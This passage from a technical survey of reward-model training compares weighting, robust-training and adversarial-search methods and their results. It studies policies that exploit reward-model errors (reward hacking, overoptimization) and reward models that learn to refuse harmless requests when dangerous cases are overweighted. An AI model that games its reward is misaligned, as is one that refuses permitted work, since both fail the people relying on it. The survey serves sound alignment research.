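Language models are harder, because a failure may need an unlikely sequence of many tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's parameters until a chosen rare output became common, then sampled from the altered model and reweighted the samples to estimate the output's probability under the original. For events with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the alteration. The comparison used the small GPT-2 model and simple events whose true probability the researchers could check, such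 as the presence of particular tokens. Yang and colleagues also point out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

Both methods reweight their results to match deployment. This is right for a test, because the developer wants the true failure rate, but in training the same correction cancels the benefit. The table compares four ways of using 20,000 pairs in the running example.

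| Training data | Dangerous pairs | Weight of a dangerous pair relative to an ordinary one | Dangerous share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sample | 2 | 1 | 0.01% | 20,000 |
| Matched sample with cost weights | 2 | 10,000 | 50% | 8 |
| Half dangerous, emphasis kept | 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 20,000 |
| Half dangerous, weighted back to deployment | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |

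If the dangerous pairs are weighted back to match the target distribution, 10,000 of them together count for no more than two did in the matched sample. Weights have little effect in a large network trained until it fits every pair, so the extra pairs would still help there, but a developer who stops training early would lose most of their value. Keeping the extra emphasis on dangerous pairs avoids this loss, but the developer has to recognise dangerous cases, find or write thousands of them, and quantify how bad a mistake is.

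### Training for the worst group

A developer who can name the dangerous groups but not the cost of a mistake can train for the worst group. Instead of the average loss, the objective is

minimise over r: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss of r on group g.

Training alternates between increasing the weight on the group with the highest current loss and updating the model on the reweighted data. This objective doesn't depend on how common each group is, so a group that makes up one ten-thousandth of deployment counts as much as any other.

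This can make a reward model less useful, as the one-parameter model shows. Its loss on ordinary pairs is lowest, at about 0.33, when it predicts that raters prefer help 90 per cent of the time. At that setting, its loss on dangerous pairs is 2.30. Shifting the prediction towards refusal lowers the loss on dangerous pairs and raises the loss on ordinary pairs until both reach 0.69. The worst group's loss is then much lower, but the model scores help and refusal equally, so it can't be used to choose between them.

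A model that can tell the groups apart need not lose majority accuracy to gain minority accuracy. On the DSP benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that a reweighted reward model raised minority accuracy from 31.5 to 72.7 per cent, while majority accuracy fell from 78.8 to 76.4 per cent. Their own method trained a specialised reward model for each group and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' score differences. It reached 74.5 per cent for minorities and kept the majority at 78.7 per cent. On their other benchmark, Personal-LLM, even plain reweighting improved accuracy for both groups. Results outside preference learning are also mixed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), worst-group training raised one classifier's minority accuracy from near zero to about half, but lowered its majority accuracy. In another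 test, majority accuracy stayed high.

Worst-group training also needs enough examples in the worst group. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this training to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its objective guards against changes in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the labels. For a simplified class of policies, the paper bounds the distance between the parameters learned from a finite sample and the ideal ones. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples from that group. If the smallest group has two pairs, adding a million ordinary conversations doesn't tighten the bound.

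### Robustness without named groups

Distributionally robust training minimises the highest loss over all distributions within a chosen distance ρ of the training data, without dividing the data into groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies it to reward models using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. At each training step, the algorithm draws a small batch of pairs, finds the permitted weights that maximise the batch's loss, and uses them to update the reward model. In a batch of ten pairs with ρ at 0.2, the two pairs with the lowest losses get no weight and the pair with the highest loss gets three times its usual weight. With ρ at 1, that pair gets all the weight.

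The reward models started from a two-billion-parameter language model, were trained on 400,000 pairs, and were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
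| Robust, ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

A little robustness improved reasoning by 4.6 points and left the average roughly unchanged, given standard errors of about half a point. More robustness severely hurt performance, and no setting raised accuracy on safety pairs. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to demanding robustness against too large a class of shifts. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) similarly argues that optimising against practically irrelevant cases can make updates overly conservative.

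The flat safety score shouldn't be surprising, because the algorithm gives extra weight to pairs with a high loss, regardless of how much harm an error on them would cause. The hardest pair in a batch may be a dangerous case that the model gets wrong, but it may equally be a mislabelled joke. The algorithm also can only reweight pairs that are already in the batch, even though the mathematical objective covers distributions that contain new cases.

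Some researchers apply the same idea when training the policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses rather than of all responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that samples low-reward responses more often, so that the policy gets more updates on rare failures. Both methods rely on the reward model to identify bad responses. If the reward model gives a lethal answer a high score, that answer won't be among the worst responses, and neither method will correct it.

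### How policy training makes rare errors common

So far the dangerous case has kept its frequency of one in 10,000. Training a policy against the reward model can change that frequency, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits this effect but does not remove it. If β is the constant that multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the policy with the best balance of score and penalty satisfies

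new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one dangerous answer by one point, while all other answers score the same. The answer's probability relative to the others rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An answer that the starting policy gave once in a million times would then appear about 2 per cent of the time. Best-of-n sampling is milder, since it can multiply an answer's frequency by at most n.

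Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy can fail completely. They treated the reward model's score as an answer's true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. A policy could raise its average score by about one point by producing answers that score above 1,000 once in every 1,000 replies, or above a million once in every million. With heavy-tailed errors, the starting policy already produces such answers often enough that the penalty for this change shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no penalty, but are no more useful than the starting policy.

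The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily good answers instead. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, including on 16,000 answers generated by a chat model. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The chat model was so unlikely to produce the highest-scoring string that using it in 1 per cent of replies would have incurred a large penalty for almost no gain. However, they expect the independence assumption to fail in practice and think future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors.

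One theoretical result is reassuring. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward model is wrong only about sufficiently unlikely answers, training against it for a limited time produces nearly the same policy as training against the true reward. Each answer's influence on an update is proportional to its current probability, so an overrated answer that the policy hardly ever gives has little effect.

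The theorem's guarantee holds only if the badly scored answers together start with a sufficiently low probability. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and the theorem's other constants set to 1, that probability must be below about one in 1.1 million. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about one in 24 billion. In either case, the theorem gives no protection against a dangerous answer that starts at one in 10,000. A 1 per cent tolerance is also generous for safety, since two policies within that tolerance can differ by one lethal answer in every 100 replies. The proof covers a single prompt and a simplified policy with exact updates.

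Shang and colleagues used four language models and 13 reward models to test how well a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the improvement in the policy trained against it. The correlation was below 0.4, even when they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors, and was sometimes negative. High average accuracy on a matched test set is therefore weak evidence that the resulting policy is good, and even weaker evidence that it is safe.

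### Searching for the reward model's failures

To supply cases that weighting cannot, developers can generate answers that the reward model scores wrongly, label them and add them to the training set. They don't have to wait for these failures to appear in usage data.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model to guide the search for answers it scores wrongly. To find good answers with wrongly low scores, they started with a policy that had learned the raters' preferences. At each step, the search took the policy's five most likely next tokens and favoured the one that gave the partial answer the lowest reward, with a further term to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with wrongly high scores, they trained a policy on reversed labels and favoured the tokens with the highest reward. Their method, REFORM, runs these searches for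 the 5 per cent of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss. It then adds the wrongly scored answers to the training data as new preference pairs and trains a new reward model from scratch.

Adding the failures to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The new reward model was on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more affected by capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent, and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent. With 512 test pairs in each case, these drops amount to three and nine pairs. But fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.51 per cent, close to chance.

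Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to search for a reward model's errors. It earned a reward for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges examined 50 of its answers for each of three large reward models, and agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79 to 100 per cent of cases. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such errors in 18 to 24 per cent of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

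Adding about 1,000 of these failures to the training data worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. With the improved reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many training steps before its quality declined. The whole process used 672 GPU hours instead of 224. The search cannot find errors that both reward models share.

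A search can also start from possible explanations for a reward model's choices. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated such explanations for 50 pairs and tested them by altering the answers. This produced six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining against these biases made three reward models less susceptible to them and largely preserved the models' general ability.

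These searches look for places where the reward model is wrong, however serious the mistake, and most of what they find is strange rather than dangerous. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, the safety score on RewardBench went from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent, so the extra training made no real difference to safety. Pathmanathan and Huang's method starts from prompts already in the dataset, so it would not discover a missing topic such as the lethal combination of medicines. Someone has to supply prompts on that topic before the search can find the bad answers.

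### When emphasis on danger teaches needless refusal

Adding weight to dangerous cases can also go too far. In the one-parameter model, counting each dangerous pair 10,000 times lowers the predicted preference for help from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. The reward model then scores refusal above help for every request, including the 9,999 in every 10,000 that are harmless. The switch happens at a weight of about 8,000. If developers set the weight by how many times as bad they think a dangerous mistake is as an ordinary one, an estimate of 5,000 produces a helpful assistant and an estimate of 10,000 produces one that refuses everything, yet nobody can estimate this ratio to within a factor of two.

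REFORM gives a small example of how this can enter real training data. In one prompt, a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. Raters preferred an answer suggesting glitter or confetti to one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules. The search then produced a rambling refusal to help with harmful or illegal activities, which the reward model scored far below both. Pathmanathan and Huang list this low score as a failure, and their rule for new pairs would rank the refusal above the cat-litter answer. That ranking is defensible, since the capsules could cause an allergic reaction, but many users would rate a refusal to help with a harmless prank poorly, as the reward model did. Pathmanathan and Huang's test of the finished policies would not have detected the problem, because it measured usefulness on a harm scale that gives a complete refusal the best possible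 score.

The flip at 8,000 depends on the model's inability to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. If it had a separate parameter for each, it would learn to refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones at any cost ratio. A developer who adds dangerous pairs should therefore also add harmless requests that resemble them, labelled to favour helping, and report the refusal rate on these requests alongside the error rate on dangerous ones.

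## Retraining experiments with importance weighting

Ackermann and colleagues tested importance weighting on reward models, with a method they call off-policy corrected reward modeling. It retrains the reward model several times while the policy is learning, using the original preference pairs and labels but new weights each time. The resulting policies did clearly better than those from ordinary training. There is little reason to credit the weights, though, because they were all close to 1 and another change to the training procedure accounts for most of the improvement.

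### Why the first reward model goes out of date

Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 80 per cent of pairs in which both answers are short, but in only 30 per cent of pairs in which both are long. The starting policy mostly writes short answers, so 95 per cent of the training pairs are short and 5 per cent are long. A reward model whose only parameter is a bonus for length learns that the longer answer wins 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 77.5 per cent of the time, and the policy learns to write longer answers. Once 90 per cent of the policy's pairs are long, the best value of that parameter would predict that the longer answer wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35 per cent of the time. The old reward model still rewards length, and a million more labels on the starting policy's answers would not correct it, because they would only make the 77.5 per cent estimate more precise.

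Statisticians call an estimate like this inconsistent because it approaches the wrong value as the amount of data grows without limit. The example is plausible. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) note in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* that ordinary RLHF more than doubled the average length of answers in AlpacaFarm, a test bed for chat assistants.

Ackermann and colleagues find that the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is usually not the one that best fits the current policy's answers. Each policy update depends on the reward model's scores, so the error carries over to the policy, which may settle on the wrong behaviour however long training lasts.

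The argument assumes a misspecified reward model, meaning one that cannot reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when this is true of every Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting one depends on which policy supplied the answers.

### The weight, the error bound and the training loop

The deployment distribution here is the set of answers that the current policy gives to the training prompts. The weight of a pair with answers A and B is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting one. The factors for the prompt and the rater's choice cancel, which leaves

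w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)],

where π(A) is the probability that a policy gives answer A to the prompt. A developer can compute all four numbers by running the two language models over the stored answers. The method does require access to the model that wrote those answers, which rules out many public datasets.

In the length example, short pairs get a weight of 0.1 / 0.95 = 0.105 and long pairs get a weight of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. With these weights, the reward model learns the correct 35 per cent.

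Ackermann and colleagues also bound the excess loss, which is the weighted reward model's loss on current answers minus that of the best available reward model. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4 × W × R + W × C × √((2 / N) × ln(2 / δ)).

N is the number of pairs, and R (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well this type of reward model can fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, but the excess loss of an unweighted reward model may not shrink to zero. The bound is loose at realistic dataset sizes. The experiments used 278,496 pairs, so with C at 10 and δ at 5 per cent, the last term is about 0.05 × W. When W is 18, the term is 0.93, which is more than the loss of a model that scores every answer equally.

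Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be far too slow, so the method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 generated answers, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Compute each pair's weight under the new policy and train a new reward model on the same pairs.
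4. Make the new policy the reference point for the penalty on moving away, reset the network that predicts future rewards, and go back to step 2.

The extra computation is modest. With a one-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors, three stages took 653 minutes, against 549 for ordinary PPO.

### What the policies gained

These experiments used a gold reward model, a stronger reward model with eight billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled the training pairs and later scored the finished policies. It always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels had none of the noise of human choices. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering short AlpacaFarm requests. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's answer above the dataset's reference answer.

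| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| Weighted Preference Optimization | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (a variant, GRPO, for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
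| Reward Learning on Policy | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Off-policy corrected, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| Off-policy corrected, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and the numbers after their names are parameter counts in billions. The three-stage method beat PPO in all six settings, by a large margin on summaries but only about three points on chat. On summaries, both methods trained on 300,000 generated answers, so the advantage there does not come from longer training. The 28-point gain with Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a poor PPO run, which scored well below DPO.

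Only the results for Pythia 1B on summaries are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two stages and 1.7 for three. Every other column reports a single run. In a separate run, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0 per cent with PPO to 62.9 after two stages and 70.4 after three, so the gain does not depend on one gold model's preferences. In another single run, which continued to five stages, the win rate levelled off at 74.9 per cent.

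### How much the weights contribute

The method simultaneously changes the reward model, changes the penalty's reference point, and resets the value network, which predicts rewards. Ackermann and colleagues tested two of these three changes separately on summarization with Pythia 1B, in one run each.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved reference point | 67.5% |
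| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, about two thirds of the full method's 12.1. The remaining 4.2-point gain is not much larger than the spread between seeds, although runs from the same starting model may vary less than that spread suggests.

Even those 4.2 points may come from retraining rather than weighting. After one stage, the policy has learned to exploit the first reward model's particular mistakes, and a second model trained on the same pairs may not share all of them. None of the published runs includes the obvious control, which is to retrain the reward model at each stage with every weight set to 1.

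Moving the reference point mostly loosens the penalty. If each stage reached its optimum against the same reward model, two stages would give the same policy as one stage with half the penalty. A weaker penalty did help ordinary PPO, which did better at a strength of 0.03 than at the 0.05 used in the main comparison. No penalty strength that Ackermann and colleagues tried made PPO perform as well as the full method, but they did not tune the penalty for their own method.

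The weights hardly varied. The flattening described earlier caps every weight at about 1.002, and it can lower weights by more than it raises them, but still only slightly. For a pair of 50-token summaries, the full importance weight is 0.8 to the power 100, or about two in ten billion, if the new policy makes each token 20 per cent less likely, and about 13,800 if it makes each token 10 per cent more likely. The next table shows these two weights after flattening and the win rates that Ackermann and colleagues measured after two stages at each setting.

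| Power | Relative weights | Weight when tokens are 20% less likely | Weight when tokens are 10% more likely | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Yes | 0.978 | 1.002 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | No | 0.978 | 1.010 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | No | 0.935 | 1.029 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | No | 0.80 | 1.10 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | No | 0.51 | 1.33 | 72.2% |

The win rate shows no trend over a thirtyfold range of powers. If weighting caused the gain, stronger weights should change the result in some regular way, at least until noise took over. Every setting beat PPO's 64.4 per cent in the same comparison, but all of them also had the moved reference point. With one seed per row, noise could still hide a small effect of the weights.

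In the length example, relative weights with a power of 0.001 correct almost nothing. The reward model would learn that the longer answer wins 77.49 per cent of the time, compared with 77.50 per cent without weights and 35 per cent with full weights.

As a rule of thumb, Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing the power so that the weight is roughly the geometric mean of the single-token ratios. They say that 0.001 does this for their chat answers of 106 tokens. But the geometric mean of 106 ratios requires a power of 1/106, or about 0.0094, so their setting is about one-ninth of what their rule recommends.

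Full importance weights appear in only one experiment, a toy problem with no language model. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to represent the surface. After training on points the first policy picked, it ranked points accurately in that area and badly elsewhere. During PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with full weights made the reward model accurate near the points the current policy picked, and the policy came close to the optimum after three stages.

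The toy problem demonstrates the mechanism under ideal conditions. It has only two dimensions, so the first policy's choices cover most of the region that later policies visit, and the weights stay manageable. The space of possible 50-token summaries is too large to cover this way.

### Other ways of keeping up with the policy

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights the DPO loss rather than a reward model's loss. It multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities of its two answers under the current policy, averaging over tokens so that long answers don't receive vanishingly small weights. It recomputes the weights for every batch.

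Unlike an importance weight, this weight is not divided by the answer's probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose that model gave answer A 40 per cent of the time and answer B 1 per cent, while the current policy gives them 20 and 10 per cent of the time. A appears 40 times as often as B in the data and gets twice the weight (0.2 against 0.1), so it counts 80 times as much, even though the policy produces it only twice as often. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the weights would be correct only if the original model had made every answer equally likely, but they accept that this may be a reasonable assumption when a developer has no access to that model. Zhou and colleagues were partly in that position, since their 63,000 pairs contained answers from GPT-4 and other models.

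In five-seed averages, the weights raised the win rate against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Plain DPO improved far more, to 37.9 and 44.2 per cent respectively, when Zhou and colleagues trained on new, freshly labelled pairs built from the starting policy's answers and GPT-4-turbo's. Some of that gain may come from the quality of GPT-4-turbo's answers rather than from a closer match to the policy.

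They also found that weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected answer worked about as well as weighting by both answers, while weighting only by the preferred answer usually did worse than plain DPO. A correction for drift should need both answers, so this suggests that the weights do something other than match distributions. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, which is presumably most useful for bad answers that the policy still gives.

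The results are also less reliable in other papers. In six comparisons by Ackermann and colleagues, Weighted Preference Optimization beat DPO three times and lost three times, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. Their weights left out an adjustment for the policy's confidence, which Zhou and colleagues found helpful. Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, also study DPO and related methods, so their results do not apply directly to reward models.

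Reward Learning on Policy uses new answers instead of importance weights. In its more successful version, Lang and colleagues draw ten answers to each prompt from the trained policy and group those that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds at least half of the answers, they take its highest-scoring member as the preferred answer and a random answer from outside the group as the rejected one. They add these synthetic pairs to the human ones, retrain the reward model, and then retrain the policy.

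This puts the right answers into the training data, but their labels are guesses. Only 59 per cent of the labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the reward model may simply learn to favour longer answers. The rule for grouping answers also changes the mix of prompts, because open-ended questions produce answers that differ. For example, it kept a request to explain why the sky is blue but dropped one about which fruit would suit a fruit salad. If the policy makes the same mistake consistently, the method labels the mistaken answer as preferred with high confidence.

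In human evaluation on AlpacaFarm, the method had a win rate of 57.4 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for PPO. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version, which did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Their version's win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B had a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *MetaRM* that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together as the policy trains. At each step, MetaRM takes unlabelled answers from the current policy and temporarily shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that spreads their scores apart. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original preference pairs at the shifted parameters, then applies that gradient to the unshifted parameters. Dou and colleagues interpret this as implicitly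 giving more weight to pairs when learning from them also helps to separate the scores of the policy's answers.

Spreading scores apart doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, however. The measure that MetaRM maximises depends only on the size of each difference, so it doesn't change if the reward model swaps the scores of a good answer and a bad one. Scores may also converge legitimately, because the policy's answers become more equal in quality. On 100 test prompts per dataset, human evaluators preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary PPO by 67 to 5 for helpfulness and by 54 to 27 for summaries, with the rest tied. The comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained each round without MetaRM's extra step, so it cannot separate the effect of that step from the effect of repeated rounds. Overoptimization appeared again in the fourth round on dialogue, when the reward kept rising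 while the win rate fell.

None of these three methods estimates the reward model's loss on the deployment distribution. Weighted Preference Optimization lacks the denominator that would make the weighted average correct, Reward Learning on Policy measures loss against guessed labels, and MetaRM has no labels for the new answers. With full weights, off-policy corrected reward modeling would estimate that loss, but the version used on language models flattens the weights, so its estimate stays close to the loss on the original answers.

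### Weighting by prompts or users, and work from 2026

All of these methods respond to changes in the policy's answers, but the weights in off-policy corrected reward modeling stay the same if users start asking more medical questions or the assistant launches in a new country.

Driss and colleagues ran the experiment closest to weighting by prompts or users. Their target set can represent a new mix of topics, but their weights also respond to faulty labels, so their gains don't show what correcting the mix of prompts would achieve alone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also retrains a reward model with one weight per pair, chosen to remove the model's reliance on superficial cues. In both experiments, the weights come from estimated effects on a test set, not from how common a prompt or group of users is in deployment.

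Other recent work addresses overoptimization without weighting pairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so its scores can adapt as the policy changes. In one case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which cites the work on off-policy correction, changes how the policy trains without changing the preference data.

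### Safety and rare prompts

Of the four methods, only MetaRM has separate results for harmlessness. Human evaluators preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO on 58 of 100 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, preferred PPO's on 18, and called the rest ties. The prompts were random test prompts rather than rare ones, and 100 is too few to measure rare failures, because a policy that gave no dangerous answers in that sample could still plausibly give them up to 3 per cent of the time. The automated evaluation does not clearly separate safety from quality, because Dou and colleagues told GPT-4 to assess potential harm on every task, including the Reddit summaries.

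Zhou et al. acknowledge that their preference data leave out safety. Lang et al. and Ackermann et al. report win rates on ordinary instructions or posts, with no separate figure for dangerous prompts. None of the four studies measured performance on rare prompts.

Full answer-probability weights could create a safety problem. Suppose the starting policy gave a dangerous answer 10 per cent of the time and training has reduced this to 0.1 per cent. The pairs that trained the reward model to score that answer low now get a weight of about 0.01, so the next reward model gets much less training to score it low, and the policy could drift back to giving it. With the flattened weights, the same pairs keep a weight of about 0.996, so the experiments avoid this problem but don't show how serious it would be with full weights.

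The moved reference point is a more immediate concern because it produced most of the measured gain. In the earlier example of an overrated dangerous answer, training multiplied the answer's odds by about 22,000. If the next reward model also overrates the answer, a second stage can multiply its odds by 22,000 again. An answer that began with odds of one in ten billion would then appear almost 5 per cent of the time.

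## Retraining experiments with optimal transport

Choosing training data by its distance from a target set makes sense only if a reward model learns more from closer data. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this on summarization in *GRAM*, without using optimal transport. Their reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. It first learns to write both answers from the prompt, which needs no preference labels, and then learns from labelled pairs.

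They varied the first stage and then trained each version on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. A comparison model skipped the first stage.

| First-stage data (100,000 unlabelled pairs of answers) | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summarization filtered out | 67.4% |
| General, including some summarization | 71.6% |
| Summarization only | 74.7% |

Unrelated data raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and using summarization data instead added another 7.3. The general mixture gave 4.2 of those 7.3 points, so a pool doesn't have to be entirely on topic to help. These are single figures with no reported spread. The summarization pairs came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, so they matched its prompts and writing style as well as the task.

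A few labels from the intended use may matter more than either. In a separate experiment, a version trained on 400,000 general pairs reached 75.6 per cent with only 3,000 labelled summaries, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8 per cent.

### How RoVRM chooses pairs

The researchers picked the domain by hand in *GRAM*, but an earlier paper by the same group, *RoVRM*, used an algorithm to make the choice. Wang and colleagues were training a reward model for questions about images. They had about 83,000 preference pairs with images, but over 340,000 text-only pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by an AI model. They trained the reward model first on text pairs, then on pairs in which a caption replaced the image, and finally on pairs with real images.

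The selection runs in the opposite order to the training. It starts by choosing the caption pairs closest to the image pairs, and then chooses the text pairs closest to the selected caption pairs. Each round has four steps:

1. Briefly train a warm-up reward model on 5,000 pairs, of which 2,000 come from the pool and 3,000 from the target data.
2. Compute the gradient of each pair's loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that the pair would make to the model. This idea comes from LESS, an influence-based method. A random projection then shrinks each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving distances.
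3. Calculate the transport cost from each candidate to each of 5,000 target pairs, and average the 5,000 costs to get the candidate's score.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest scores: 10,000 caption pairs and 20,000 text pairs.

By the paper's timings, both rounds together take about 51 GPU-hours.

### Selected pairs against random pairs and all pairs

The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter assistant, with the reward model used either for best-of-n sampling or for reinforcement learning (RL). LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about images, and GPT-4 scores the answers. The hallucination rate comes from another benchmark, AMBER, and lower is better.

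| Reward model's training data | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-n | LLaVA-Bench, RL | Hallucination, best-of-n | Hallucination, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs only | 73.6 | 72.8 | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| With random text and caption pairs | 77.2 | 74.2 | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| With all text and caption pairs | 80.6 | 75.2 | 25.1% | 32.2% |
| With selected text and caption pairs | 82.0 | 78.3 | 23.9% | 23.4% |

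Selected pairs beat random ones by 4.8 points on LLaVA-Bench with best-of-n and by 4.1 with RL. They beat the full dataset by less, 1.4 and 3.1 points respectively. The biggest gap in the table is in hallucination after RL, where the rate was 32.2 per cent with the full dataset, 23.4 per cent with selected pairs and 24.3 per cent with a random subset. Nearly all the benefit on this measure therefore came from using fewer text and caption pairs, regardless of which ones.

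The comparison with the full dataset also slightly favors selection, because Wang and colleagues tried several subset sizes on LLaVA-Bench and another of their test benchmarks and kept the sizes that did best. With text pairs, 20,000 did better than 40,000. The comparison with random pairs is fairer, and selected pairs did better on almost every measure for both sizes of assistant. One exception was the share of objects in the image that an answer mentions, which was slightly lower after RL.

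Including text pairs mattered much more than choosing among them. Dropping the text phase lowered the best-of-n score on LLaVA-Bench from 82.0 to 71.3. The source of the text pairs mattered too. When Wang and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and applied the same selection method, hallucination after RL rose to 32.7 per cent, worse than training on image pairs alone. Selection can only rank the pairs in the pool, so the closest pairs in a poor pool may still be unhelpful.

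### What the transport score measures

The published score makes little use of optimal transport. Each transport problem in step 3 has one candidate gradient on one side and one target gradient on the other, so only one transport plan is possible, and the optimal transport distance is simply the distance between the two gradients. The score is therefore the candidate's average distance to the target pairs.

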